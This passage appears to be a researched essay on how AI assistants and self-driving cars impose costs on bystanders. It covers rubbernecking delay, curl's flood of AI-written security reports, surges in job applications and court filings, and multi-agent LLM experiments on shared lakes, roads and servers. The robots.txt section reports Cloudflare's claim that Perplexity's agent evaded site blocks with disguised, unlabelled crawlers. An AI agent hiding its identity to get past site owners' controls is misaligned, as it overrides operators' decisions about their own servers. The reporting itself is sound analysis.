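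Virginia's average is 37 times California's median, but it excludes crashes with no visible effect. If those crashes caused no delay, the average over all 840 would be about 11 vehicle-hours. The rest of the difference is unsurprising, since a few very long queues will pull any average well above the median.

Chung and Recker also found that the delay was greater when the road was already busy, when the crash took longer to clear and when more people were injured. It was smaller at night, probably because there was less traffic.

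### Curiosity or caution

Drivers slow down beside a crash to look at it, but they may also be worried about debris or someone stepping into the road, or they may brake at the sight of flashing lights. Some drivers passing a police stop are presumably checking their own speed. According to California transport department figures in the Los Angeles Times' *Freeway a Mess?*, a freeway can lose up to 26 per cent of its capacity when a crash or a police stop is in view.

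Several measurements in the helicopter study by Knoop and colleagues suggest that drivers were distracted, though the researchers accept that drivers may have been taking extra care because people were working on the road. At Apeldoorn, drivers sped up as soon as they had passed the best view. They also seemed slow to respond to the car in front, taking between 2.9 and 3.9 seconds on average, compared with 1.3 in normal traffic. A cautious driver would leave more room but ought to be at least as alert as usual. The reaction times are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers inferred them by fitting a model of how one car follows another, and a driver who deliberately lets the car in front pull away might also appear slow to react.

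The team filmed a second crash the same day, on the A15 near Gorinchem, where traffic in the opposite direction was light and never formed a queue. Drivers in the fast lane still slowed from about 70 miles an hour to 55, and were slowest about 30 metres after passing the last wreck. The researchers suggest that drivers were looking at the traffic jam on the other side, or hadn't yet noticed how much they had slowed.

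The link between injuries and delay in Orange County doesn't prove that rubbernecking causes the delay. A worse crash gives drivers more to look at, but it also brings more ambulances and more people on foot.

### Hiding the crash

A screen around a crash hides the view but leaves most of the danger, so it offers another way to test for curiosity. The Association for Psychological Science's *A Psychological Solution Prevents Rubbernecking* describes an experiment by Nicholas Colon and two colleagues at the University of Central Florida. They had 54 students wear eye-tracking goggles and drive in a simulator at 55 miles an hour. The students came upon a burning crash surrounded by emergency vehicles. Those who could see it looked to the side of the road for about 12 seconds on average. A screen that hid the whole scene reduced this to about 4 seconds, but one that hid most of it made almost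 no difference, perhaps because the students were trying to see round it.

Curiosity explains a lot of the looking. But a screen might not shorten a real queue by two-thirds, since drivers may still leave a large gap while glancing at the screen. The full screen also hid the emergency vehicles, so the experiment can't show whether the wreck or the flashing lights drew more attention.

Evidence from actual roads is weaker. In Virginia, crashes beside a concrete barrier were less likely to affect traffic on the other side, and caused less delay when they did. Masinick and Teng conclude that barriers are effective, but neither result is statistically significant by the usual standard. They also recorded the barriers' positions in 2004, four years after the crashes, and some were too low to block every driver's view.

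Portable screens have practical problems as well. The Dutch government told the lower house of parliament that its road agency had experimented from 1997 to 2007 with screens 100 to 200 metres long that fitted only on guardrails. Many crash sites had no guardrail in the right place. Putting a screen on the central strip meant closing a lane, and the screens caught the wind easily. In 2007 the agency bought 22 free-standing screens instead, and its staff now decide at each crash whether clearing it will take long enough to justify a screen.

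In England, the Highways Agency tried screens on the M1 in Bedfordshire, as Commercial Motor reported, and found them effective in pilot studies. The agency bought 3,000 in 2009. The Independent quotes an official estimate that they bring an average benefit of £194,000 per incident, which seems very high. Even if an hour of a driver's time were worth £20, the screens would have to save 9,700 vehicle-hours per incident, and the worst delay Chung and Recker found in Orange County was 1,445. The estimate may include the value of preventing further crashes, and crews presumably reserve the screens for the worst incidents, but the figure still needs much better support than a single average.

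### What a two-second gap costs

Suppose the passenger who wants to look at a crash is queuing in a lane that lets through 2,000 cars an hour. When her self-driving car reaches the front, it slows down for her and opens an extra two-second gap. If the queue lasts another 30 minutes, the 1,000 cars behind hers will each pass the crash two seconds later, because the lane has no spare capacity to make up the time. The total delay is 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes. Valued at $20 an hour, that delay is worth about $11, or just over a cent per car.

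This is the marginal external cost of her request, which here equals the extra gap multiplied by the number of cars still to pass. Many of those cars may not have joined the queue yet, so the cost depends on how long the queue will last, which she can't tell from the headlights behind her. If the queue had five minutes left instead of thirty, the same gap would cost less than $2.

A lane full of rubberneckers will probably carry fewer than 2,000 cars an hour. At the Apeldoorn rate of 1,230, only 615 cars would pass in the half-hour and the cost would be about $7. The cost would be even lower if a car from the next lane moved into the gap.

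The gap also has to be open when her car reaches the front of the queue. If she drops back in the middle of the queue but closes up before reaching the crash, nobody behind her gets home any later.

With no queue, the cost is close to zero, though a car or two might have to brake or change lanes. But if the road is almost full and still moving, one car slowing down could start a queue that would not otherwise have formed. Because a jammed road carries fewer cars, that queue could last well after she has gone. The cost might then be far more than $11 and very hard to predict.

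### Looking without slowing

Human drivers find it hard to look at a crash without delaying the people behind them. Knoop and colleagues suggest that drivers who shift their attention to a crash react more slowly, and that they leave a longer gap because they are at greater risk of crashing. If so, the gap that delays the drivers behind is also a sensible precaution for someone who isn't watching the road.

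A passenger in a self-driving car doesn't need that precaution. She can stare at the wreck while the car keeps its normal distance, without delaying other drivers. Asking the car to slow down is a separate request for a longer look. If the wreck is visible for 100 metres, she will see it for just under four seconds at 60 miles an hour, or for 16 seconds at 14 miles an hour. But if there is a queue, slowing down delays other people most and adds least to her view, because she has already crawled most of the way to the crash and had plenty of time to look.

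Self-driving cars that keep their normal distance could shorten the queues that human drivers cause. If half the cars passing the van at Apeldoorn had left the usual 1.9 seconds and the other half 2.9, each lane would have discharged about 1,500 cars an hour instead of 1,230. That would be enough to prevent a queue on a road where 1,400 cars an hour were arriving in each lane. The gain would be smaller if the self-driving cars left extra room near emergency crews, as their makers might well want them to.

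Once the delay is a separate request, the car's software can grant it, refuse it or change it into something that holds up other drivers less. The car could slow down only when its sensors detect no one close behind, or offer to leave at the next exit and come back along a quieter road. If there is a queue, it could use live traffic data to estimate how long the queue will last and tell her how much delay the look would cause.

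It could also keep moving, record the scene with its cameras and let her watch it later. That would spare the drivers behind, but the injured people are bystanders too, and they may mind being filmed much more than a commuter minds losing two seconds. The Independent reports that police stopped 20 drivers for filming a serious accident on the A14 in Cambridgeshire, and that the drivers could face careless driving charges. Such a charge concerns how someone drives, so it would do little to protect crash victims from being filmed by a passenger in a self-driving car.

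## Other people's attention and bandwidth

A user might ask an AI assistant for a complaint to a tribunal, forty job applications or a report on a software flaw. The assistant can write any of these within minutes, but someone still has to read them. The reader's attention is a congestible resource, because time spent on one message leaves less for the rest. The reader and the other people waiting for her reply are all bystanders to the user's request.

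Until recently, the effort of writing limited what people sent. Suppose a complaint takes three hours to write and half an hour to read. Only people who care enough to spend three hours on it will send one. If an assistant cuts the writing to five minutes, people who care much less will complain too, and each complaint will still take half an hour to read, six times as long as the user spent writing it.

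The effort of writing a complaint used to act as a crude filter. It hardly affected a lawyer who drafts complaints all day, but it stopped many people who write slowly or in a second language, however strong their case. When AI assistants do the writing, more good complaints get through as well as more bad ones. Whether the extra messages do more harm than good depends on how much they matter and what they displace, so an overflowing inbox alone doesn't prove that they do.

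### Security reports at curl

curl is a free program that transfers data over the internet. Daniel Stenberg, its lead developer, thinks it may have thirty billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and much else. A handful of maintainers check every report of a possible security flaw, and until early 2026 the project paid a bounty for the real ones.

Many of the AI-written reports that arrived in 2025 were worthless. In his weekly letter of December 20, 2025, Stenberg wrote that none of the twelve submissions through the project's reporting site described a real vulnerability. Some better reports came by other routes. He felt he had spent the whole week on security. LWN, a news site for Linux developers, describes his attempts to stop the junk. When a form asked people whether they had used AI, they admitted it for three or four reports and then stopped. Bans failed because people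 could open a new account the next day, and public shaming only partly worked. The project ended the bounty on February 1, 2026.

When the reports improved, the maintainers had even more work. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that the junk had stopped in March but reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. About 15 to 16 per cent described real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI, and more of the rest identified ordinary bugs. By late May the project was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. At that pace, it was receiving roughly one report of a real vulnerability a week.

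For each report of a real flaw, the maintainers have to confirm it, write a fix, work out when the mistake first appeared and draft a public warning. Stenberg wrote in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that the reports took up almost all his days, and that his wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they were seeing the same trend.

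Some critics of AI advise him to ignore these reports. In *ignore the slop*, he answers that most are accurate, though far too long, and that ignoring real flaws would leave curl's users exposed.

The project did ignore them for all of July 2026. The maintainers rested and reviewed new features and fixes. The security work had kept the people who contributed those changes waiting. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg reported that no emergency arose and that no company bought a support contract to keep its access open. He couldn't yet say whether attackers had gained anything from the month off, but thought it unlikely.

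A report that arrived on September 15 described a flaw in curl that could let a malicious server run its own code on someone's machine. A researcher at Anthropic had found it with an AI scanner. The attack would be extremely hard to carry out, but the flaw was still one of curl's worst in a long time, and the maintainers brought their next release forward by two weeks to fix it. One such report may be worth more than a hundred about trivial flaws, but someone has to read them all to find it.

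Many of the rest are trivial. Stenberg writes in *Scrutinize our assessments* that AI models now find flaws that appear only when a program combines curl's options in ways nobody is likely to use. The maintainers can't simply dismiss these, because a reporter can appeal to the body that catalogues vulnerabilities. Since October 26, the project has asked people to report minor flaws in public, so that outsiders can share the work. Attackers can read the public reports too, so some of the harm from the flood of reports now falls on people who use curl.

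In November the curl project received 45 findings from a single AI scan, and the maintainers worked through them within days. Stenberg counted 41 that identified real flaws, five of them vulnerabilities and 36 ordinary bugs. Of the other four, three weren't bugs and one had the problem backwards. In a year, curl's problem has changed from worthless reports to valid ones that arrive faster than a few people can handle them.

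Assistants can also save maintainers time. A good report includes a reproducer, a short program that triggers the flaw, and if the sender leaves it out, the maintainers have to write one. Writing one used to be a difficult part of a reporter's job, but Stenberg says it now takes a prompt or two. He also asks for an opening paragraph in which a human explains the problem in a few sentences. A user who had her assistant write the reproducer and wrote the opening paragraph herself would impose much less on the maintainers she was trying to help.

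### Job applications

British graduate employers receive an average of 140 applications for each vacancy, up 14 per cent in a year. The Institute of Student Employers' *How employers are actually managing record applications* (2026) puts the average at 38 two decades ago and 86 ten years later, so it had more than doubled before AI assistants were available. The institute attributes the recent surge partly to AI, but also to fewer vacancies and wider entry criteria.

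American figures need similar care, because assistants probably account for only part of the rise in applications per hire. Axios (2026) reports that recruiters process about 291 applications for every person hired, compared with roughly 100 in early 2021. But *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications* (Burleigh, 2026) gives a much smaller rise, measured from before the pandemic. Applications per hire also go up when companies hire fewer people.

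An extra job application is worth less to society than an extra bug report, even when the applicant is well qualified. Fixing one bug doesn't stop anyone from fixing another, but a job that goes to one applicant is lost to the rest, so society gains from the extra application only if the employer ends up with a better match.

Some evidence suggests that employers and workers are being matched less well. Writing a tailored cover letter used to take effort, and *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) found that employers on Freelancer.com, a site where people bid for short jobs, would pay considerably more for workers who had made that effort. Employers were no longer willing to do so once AI tools could write such letters. The paper also used a model of the market to simulate what happens if written applications reveal nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hired the most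 able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often than before and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often.

That simulation is an extreme case, since letters may still reveal something. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied what happened when a large online work platform gave some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. Their letters matched the job posts more closely, but the correlation between a well-matched letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52 per cent, and by more among experienced employers. Employers began to rely more on workers' past jobs, which presumably makes it harder for newcomers to get a first job.

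One hiring specialist told Fortune in *Job seekers aren't imagining things* (2026) that hiring teams now spend more time on applications and learn less from each. *'No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people'* (Cawley, 2026) reports a survey in which 90 per cent of recruiters admitted having turned away real candidates they took for AI. A recruiter who did this once in a year would count towards that figure, so it is weak evidence of how many good applicants lose out. Employers can also have AI read applications first, which saves staff time but leaves some applicants wondering whether a person ever saw their work.

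### Tribunals and courts

Australia's Fair Work Commission, which rules on disputes between workers and employers, used to receive slightly more than 30,000 cases a year. Dynamic Business reports that the commission received 44,075 in the year to June 2025, and that its president, Adam Hatcher, expected between 50,000 and 55,000 the following year. By the end of April 2026 it had already received 44,039, according to The Nightly's *AI-fuelled surge in unfair dismissal, other claims ‘placing strain’*. At that pace, the full-year total would be about 53,000.

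Hatcher told a meeting of barristers that "the only reasonable inference" was that AI was the main cause of the rise in dismissal claims, and that AI-generated language in the applications was the first clue. *Drowning in dismissal claims* (Shannon and Rothfield, 2026) reports that the commission's preliminary research suggests 40 to 50 per cent of applicants in dismissal cases use AI. Many of them would surely have applied anyway, so the research supports his inference but doesn't show how many cases AI has added.

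The commission has since described how AI could add cases. In guidance from August 2026, which Wolters Kluwer (2026) summarizes, it explains that AI tools reduce the administrative and emotional strain that used to make some people give up before applying. The tools also guide people through the procedure and assess their chances. Someone who was unfairly sacked and would once have given up can now get a hearing, and her claim has value even though it makes others wait. Another person may apply only because his assistant was too optimistic. The yearly totals count both cases the same way.

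The delay also falls on people with urgent cases. According to iTnews in *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings*, the workload is affecting the commission's ability to hear important cases and decide them in time. Since October 20, 2026, anyone who uses AI to prepare documents for the commission has had to disclose this and check the content, as Elachi, Kondilios and Bechara (2026) explain in *Mopping up AI Slop*. People soon stopped admitting to AI use on curl's form, but the commission, unlike curl, can impose serious consequences for breaking its rules.

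eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports that people without a lawyer filed about 23,000 new lawsuits a year in American federal courts between 2005 and 2022, then 27,370 in 2023, 31,478 in 2024 and 41,490 in 2025. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, calculate that their share of non-prisoner civil cases rose from a steady 11 per cent to 16.8 per cent. The increase came in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where a plaintiff mostly needs to set out clearly what happened, and there was almost none in patent and securities fraud cases, which demand sustained expertise.

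Shah and Levy also ran an AI detector on a random sample of 1,600 complaints. It flagged 1 per cent of those from 2023 and 18 per cent of those from early 2026, and it wrongly flagged only one from before the AI period. They don't claim to have proved that AI caused the surge, because everyone gained access to AI at once, so there was no comparison group. But the share had barely moved for two decades, and it is hard to think of another explanation that fits the timing so well.

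Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, finds that average quarterly filings of federal civil cases rose by only 2.9 per cent after ChatGPT's release, because people with lawyers filed slightly fewer. But cases without lawyers take up a disproportionate share of judges' attention, since judges must read the papers charitably and often have to explain the procedure. In the second quarter of 2025, such cases generated 158 per cent more docket entries (records of motions, orders, hearings and the like) in their first 180 days than before AI. The number of these cases had risen by only about 80 per cent in 2025, so each one is probably also producing more paperwork.

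Most of these lawsuits fail. Cohen-Sasson found that courts dismissed 61.1 per cent of complaints that looked AI-written, compared with 53.6 per cent of similar complaints that did not, although the apparently AI-written ones cited more law. Assistants may be drafting bad complaints, or they may be helping people with weaker cases to file at all. Such lawsuits usually failed before AI, too. *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*, in the ABA Journal, cites a study in which plaintiffs without lawyers lost 96 per cent of the time between 1998 and 2017. Shah and Levy see little change in the quality of cases since then. If the success rate has held up, the courts are hearing many more losing cases and a few more that deserve to win.

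*AI-Powered Pro Se Litigation Is Flooding Federal Courts*, by ArentFox Schiff, reports that judges have called the trend an "existential threat" to the federal courts while accepting that AI could widen access to justice. Judges have few ways to protect themselves. A federal court can't close to new cases the way the science-fiction magazine Clarkesworld temporarily closed to submissions in 2023, when it received five times its usual number. Only Congress can create more permanent judgeships.

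### Visits to websites

An assistant that looks something up for its user takes up a website's bandwidth and computing power. When a user asks which hotel allows dogs and her assistant opens twelve hotel websites, her request puts load on those sites. Crawling, in which an AI company copies huge numbers of pages to train its models, also puts load on websites, but that load doesn't come from a user's request.

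The best-known figures on automated traffic mostly concern crawling. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in 2025 that the bandwidth it used for images, video and other media had grown by 50 per cent since January 2024, largely because of programs collecting material for AI models. It also said, in a statement republished by The Signpost (2025), that bots accounted for 65 per cent of its most expensive traffic but only about 35 per cent of its page views.

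Bots cost the Wikimedia Foundation more to serve than human readers do because of the pages they read. People tend to look at the same popular pages, which the foundation keeps in caches around the world. The foundation's *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia* explains that these caches often handle human requests. Crawlers also open pages that hardly anybody visits, and those requests go through to the main data centres. The extra load leaves less spare capacity for when a big news event sends millions of readers to the site at once.

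Neither figure shows how much of the traffic came from users' requests. The foundation identified bots by looking for visitors that didn't run web pages' code as a browser would. This method shows that a program made the visit, but not why. An assistant fetching one article for one user might count as a bot, while an assistant working inside an ordinary browser would probably count as a person. It would be wrong to attribute all, or even most, of the 65 per cent to users' requests.

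Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, saw 20 to 25 million requests a day in 2025 from the tool that the AI search company Perplexity uses to open pages for its users. By comparison, Wikimedia's sites alone serve about 25 billion page views a month, or more than 800 million a day. The extra traffic would be barely noticeable on the average website, but it might matter for a small site that suddenly became the best answer to a popular question.

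### Whether assistants must obey a site's rules for bots

Websites can publish a file called robots.txt, listing the pages that bots should leave alone. The file can't block bots, so it works only if they obey it. In August 2025, Cloudflare and Perplexity disagreed over whether Perplexity was obeying these files.

Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025) describes a test on new websites that the company set up and no search engine had indexed. Cloudflare used robots.txt to forbid all bots and added rules to block Perplexity's known ones, but Perplexity still answered questions about the sites in detail. According to Cloudflare, when Perplexity was blocked, it switched to crawlers disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser, with changing internet addresses. Cloudflare puts this disguised traffic at 3 to 6 million requests a day.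 In the same test, ChatGPT read robots.txt and stopped crawling.

Perplexity disputed the findings, saying that Cloudflare had mistaken an outside browser service's traffic for Perplexity's, and that opening a page because a user has just asked about it isn't crawling. Cloudflare had indeed triggered the visits by typing in questions. It also sells bot-blocking tools, so it gains when site owners worry about bots. But neither point would excuse Perplexity if it did disguise its visits.

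AI companies have published different policies on these visits. In their 2025 documentation, Google and Perplexity wrote that tools acting on a user's request generally ignore robots.txt, because a person asked for the page. Anthropic wrote that its equivalent tool follows the file. OpenAI's tool followed it in Cloudflare's test, but the company later told site owners that the file might not apply to visits that a user starts.

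The argument for ignoring the file is that an assistant does for a user what a browser has always done. If she may read a page herself, it seems odd that a website could forbid her to use software that reads it for her, especially if she is blind or can't use a mouse. The load on the website is also much the same if the assistant opens the pages she would have opened. The argument gets weaker as the number of pages grows, since an assistant might look at three hundred hotels for a user who would have given up after three.

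Website owners can lose advertising income as well as bandwidth. Many rely on ads to pay for their pages, and ads work only if people see them. An owner might therefore welcome a million readers but object to a million visits from software, even though the load on the servers is the same.

Amazon took a similar complaint to court. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an assistant that can shop for users. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products weren't welcome in the Amazon store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to label the assistant's visits in a way that would have let Amazon recognize and block them. In November 2025, Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorized access to computers, and a similar California law.

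Amazon argued that Comet broke its terms of service, made shopping on the site worse and put customers' privacy at risk. It also said it had to filter out AI traffic before charging advertisers, as EMARKETER explains in *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*. Perplexity replied that the assistant did Amazon no real harm. A district court sided with Amazon in March 2026 and ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of the store while the case continued.

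On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted the order. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the judges' description of the assistant, which takes screenshots on the user's own computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions on where to go next. The judges concluded that the user is the one who visits Amazon, with the assistant's help, so Perplexity probably hadn't broken the law. They also found that the balance of harms favoured Perplexity.

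The Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed the outcome in *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*. It had joined the American Civil Liberties Union in urging the judges to reject Amazon's broader reading of the law. The case has gone back to the lower court, and Retail Insight Network notes that the judges limited their ruling to the facts before them. A court might well rule differently on an assistant that runs entirely on a company's servers.

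The ruling is about who counts as the visitor under a law against hacking. It doesn't settle whether the visitor should follow the owner's rules, or who should pay for the load. Whether the assistant should label itself honestly seems to me an easier question. Doing so hardly affects the user unless the site then turns her assistant away, and it lets the owner of an overloaded server decide which traffic to slow down first.

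### How a full inbox differs from a full road

The attention that a request takes from other people is hard to measure because it is rarely recorded. Traffic engineers can estimate the delay that one slow car causes because sensors record how many vehicles pass and how fast, and web servers log every request. But few readers note how many minutes each message took, and a worker waiting for a tribunal hearing can't know that she would have had it a month earlier if fewer people had applied. The formula for the delay that one more car adds to a crowded road would also work for a tribunal, but most of the numbers are missing.

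Unlike drivers in a traffic jam, who all get through eventually, some messages in a full inbox never get read. Suppose a recruiter has time to read 50 applications and picks them at random. If 100 people apply, the best candidate has an even chance of being read. If 291 apply, that chance falls to about one in six. The company is now much more likely to miss the best candidate, but tracking the recruiter's hours would not reveal the problem because she works no longer than before.

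An extra car also never helps the drivers behind it, but an extra message may be worth far more to the reader than the time it takes, which makes the assistant's decision harder. A self-driving car can see brake lights, but an assistant writing up a serious flaw in curl can't see whether seven other people have already reported it, because the project keeps such reports private. For minor flaws, it can now search the public list before it sends anything.

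## Experiments with many AI agents sharing one resource

While an assistant carries out one user's request, copies of it may be handling similar requests from thousands of other people. Researchers simulate this by giving a group of AI agents one resource to share. In most experiments, each agent is a separate copy of a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The agent reads a description of the situation, makes a choice, learns the result and chooses again.

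The experiments test two kinds of problem. In a commons, such as a lake where several people fish, overuse destroys the supply, so everyone does better in the long run if each takes less. In a congestion game, agents have to spread out. If 100 drivers choose between two identical roads, they do best with 50 on each. If all 100 avoid the first road to leave it free for others, the second is jammed while the first sits empty.

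### Sharing a lake or a battery

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, an early and much-cited commons experiment. Five copies of a model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches and discuss the results, and then the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. The group can take 50 tons a month forever. If it takes 60, the 40 tons left grow back to only 80. A second version of the experiment uses pasture instead of fish, and a third uses clean river water.

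The best of the 15 models, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for a full year in 53 per cent of runs. Most of the others ran out within about two months. The researchers then applied an old moral test, which asks what would happen if everybody did the same. They told each agent that if everyone took more than a stated amount, there would be less next month. With this added sentence, groups lasted four months longer on average. But it also gave the agents the sustainable amount, which they otherwise had to work out for themselves, and that may explain some of the improvement.

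Newer models still overuse a commons in some conditions. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of one model play electricity users with a surplus by day and a shortage at night. The agents could store power, cut their own use, or add to and draw on a shared reserve that partly refilled itself. Each agent had instructions to keep its own supply going and couldn't communicate with the others.

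The experiment used GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3. All three preserved the reserve when the group's needs did not exceed its maximum refill rate. When the group needed 20 per cent more than that, the agents overdrew. By rounds five to seven, the reserve had fallen below the level at which it refills fastest, and the same agents later got less than they needed.

Selfishness alone doesn't explain this. The researchers calculated that purely self-interested agents would have kept the reserve healthy if they valued each round at 95 per cent of the one before. The models behaved more like agents that cared much less about later rounds, and they harmed themselves as well as each other.

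### Fifty drivers and a warning

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, tested a congestion game with two identical roads. If n of N drivers choose a road, it takes

20 + 80n/N minutes,

so everyone needs 60 minutes when the drivers split evenly. Fifty copies of GPT-5.4-mini chose a road each day for 60 days. Each agent could see its own last five trips, and the researchers varied what else it learned.

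With no further information, nearly every agent switched roads every day, so the jam moved with them and the average trip took 96 minutes. Reporting the previous day's travel times on both roads cut the average to 71 minutes, and naming only the road that had been less crowded cut it to 64. The average rose to 95 minutes when that tip included one more sentence, warning that many drivers would see it and switch, so the quieter road might become congested.

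The agents had apparently expected each other to follow the tip, and stayed away from the road it named. About 96 per cent of them ended up on the other road. With 47 drivers on the busy road and three on the quiet one, a trip on the busy road takes 95.2 minutes and a driver who switched would need only 26.4, but hardly any agents switched. The researchers let all ten warned groups continue to day 100, and none of them recovered.

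Warning a few agents led to shorter trips than warning everyone or no one. In groups of 20 where unwarned agents saw the previous day's travel times, the average trip took 71 minutes with nobody warned, 65 with five agents warned and 95 with all 20 warned. The unwarned agents tended to crowd onto whichever road had been faster, and the five who stayed away from it made the traffic more balanced.

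The size of the effect depends on the model. The warning added only about three minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and five for Gemini 3.5 Flash. When GPT-5.4-mini reasoned before answering, its warned groups averaged 70 to 75 minutes instead of about 92. But the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, jammed one road at around 90 minutes even without the warning. Every version of the prompt also included an instruction to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged agents to second-guess each other.

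People did much better. The researchers tested 12 groups of 20 and paid participants more for shorter trips. Trips averaged about 62 minutes whether people saw the travel times or the tip with the warning. Tossing coins would have given roughly the same average. Some people reliably took the quieter road and others reliably avoided it, so their habits balanced out, whereas nearly all the copies of GPT had the same habit. The comparison is loose because the agents had no money at stake and the researchers ran the two experiments at different times.

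The researchers also put people and GPT agents on the same roads, with the warning, in 24 groups of 20.

| Agents in the group | Average trip for people (minutes) | Average trip for agents (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 | 61.2 |
| 10 | 57.2 | 66.5 |
| 15 | 43.5 | 80.2 |

People gradually learned to take the road that the agents avoided. If real navigation assistants made this mistake, their own users would suffer most, and many other drivers would have shorter trips. An assistant can therefore use a shared road badly without hurting bystanders, and a researcher who measured only the average trip would miss who gained and who lost.

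### Six jobs where eight were possible

In a second study, *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), each agent had one computing job to finish before a deadline. Server A could run six jobs per round and server B could run two. A had just recovered from an outage, but the outdated official status report still listed it as unavailable. Nine agents had jobs left, with one round to go. All nine saw a correct record showing that a request to A had just succeeded. They couldn't talk to each other, and each had instructions to finish its own job.

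If m agents choose A and the rest choose B, the number of jobs finished is

min(m, 6) + min(9 − m, 2).

The group finishes eight jobs, the most the servers can run, when six or seven agents are at A. When all nine are at A, the group finishes six, and three agents miss the deadline while B sits idle.

Four of the five models tested (Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol) sent all or nearly all of their requests to A and finished about six jobs. The fifth, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, used both servers but sent too many requests to the smaller one and averaged 4.9 jobs. The agents didn't know that nine of them remained. Telling Haiku and Luna this made no difference overall.

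The agents all received the same text and couldn't see or imitate one another's choices. Each copy of a model has the same chance of choosing A when it reads the same words, so if that chance is close to 100 per cent, the whole group chooses A.

To break the pattern, the researchers gave each agent a number without saying what it was for. The nine agents in a group either all got the same number or each got a different one. Both arrangements used the same 24 numbers equally often, across 24 groups. Nine Sol groups and 13 Gemini groups finished all eight jobs when their agents had different numbers, compared with no Sol groups and one Gemini group when the agents shared a number.

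The total number of agents choosing A barely changed. For Sol, it was 160 out of 216 with shared numbers and 158 with different ones. But agents in the same group tended to make the same choice when they shared a number, while most groups with different numbers had a mix of choices. In a related test, Sol never chose B when its number was below 0.7 and usually did when it was higher, although nothing in the instructions suggested such a rule. Haiku ignored the numbers and chose A every time, so giving agents different numbers can't be relied on to work for every model.

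The same study also found that caution wasted capacity. At an earlier stage, when no agent had yet tried server A since its recovery, Luna and Haiku made 1,152 choices under the basic instructions or a reminder of the rules, and never tested it. After the researchers added a 69-word note saying that A might recover, Haiku agents tried it up to 99 per cent of the time, depending on the layout of the status report. Most of those groups then crowded onto A and left B empty.

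Crowding is sometimes harmless. If six jobs are left instead of nine, every agent can choose A and finish. They can also all finish if there is a second round before the deadline, because the three agents that couldn't use A in the first round can try again.

### Caring about others and coordinating with them

Calculations by Ezaki and colleagues suggest that the nine agents would have finished only slightly more jobs if each had cared about the other eight. The calculations assume that each agent knows the situation and picks A with the same probability, independently of the rest. If every agent looks after only its own job, the stable probability is 0.81, and the group finishes 7.29 jobs on average. If every agent cares only about the group's total, the best probability is 0.74, and the average is 7.40.

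Going from complete selfishness to complete concern for the group therefore adds about 0.1 jobs, and telling each agent which server to use adds another 0.6. Even at the best probability, a group finishes all eight jobs only about 54 per cent of the time, almost exactly the rate for the Gemini groups with different numbers (13 out of 24).

The agents in this study had no shared goal, so the study doesn't directly test whether giving them one would help. An earlier experiment by the same researchers gave a group of agents a shared loss to avoid and a target for how many should take part. Agents who saw the same identifier still all made the same choice, while giving agents private random numbers brought the results close to what independent choices would achieve.

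An assistant might need two separate abilities. One is restraint, taking less when that leaves more for others. The other is coordination, doing something different from the other assistants so that their choices fit together. When a passenger wants her car to slow down beside a crash, the car needs only restraint, because the drivers behind her are better off if it keeps moving, whatever the other cars do.

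Choosing between two routes mostly requires coordination. An assistant that sends its user on the longer route to spare other drivers does some good if most assistants don't do the same. But if they all read the same traffic data and make that choice at once, they jam the longer route. Fishing requires some restraint as well as coordination, since the group has to limit its total catch and agree on who catches what. When the GovSim researchers stopped the agents from talking, overuse rose by 22 per cent.

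Engineers solved a simple version of the coordination problem long before chatbots. When a server turns programs away, each one waits a random time before trying again, so that they don't all come back at once. This works even if each program is designed only to get its own request through.

### Whether more capable agents do better

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) uses "intelligence" in an unusual sense. Johnson made agents more "sophisticated" by giving them different underlying models, letting them learn from rewards, or letting them sense which others behaved like them and form groups. The experiment used seven agents built on six very small models, with 124 to 410 million parameters, and did not compare them with large models.

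In each round, every agent either requests a shared resource or holds back, and the resource overloads if requests exceed its capacity. The simplest population overloaded it least when it could serve fewer than about half the agents, but when it could serve more than half, agents that had different models and could learn almost never overloaded it. Johnson concludes that seven electric cars sharing two charging stations should run identical cheap software, but that diverse models that learn are worth paying for if the cars share five stations.

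Sophisticated agents tend to form groups that act together, usually two groups of three and one agent alone. Three cars can therefore arrive at once, which is too many for two charging stations but not for four.

The result for scarce resources is less surprising given that the agents in the simplest population were coin flips, weighted so that the expected number of requests exactly matched the capacity. Setting those weights required knowing both the capacity and the number of agents. With one place for seven agents, such coin flips overload the resource about 26 per cent of the time and leave it unused about 34 per cent of the time. The most elaborate population overloaded it in 91.5 per cent of rounds. This is a strong argument for well-chosen randomness, but it doesn't show that a less intelligent model would have done better.

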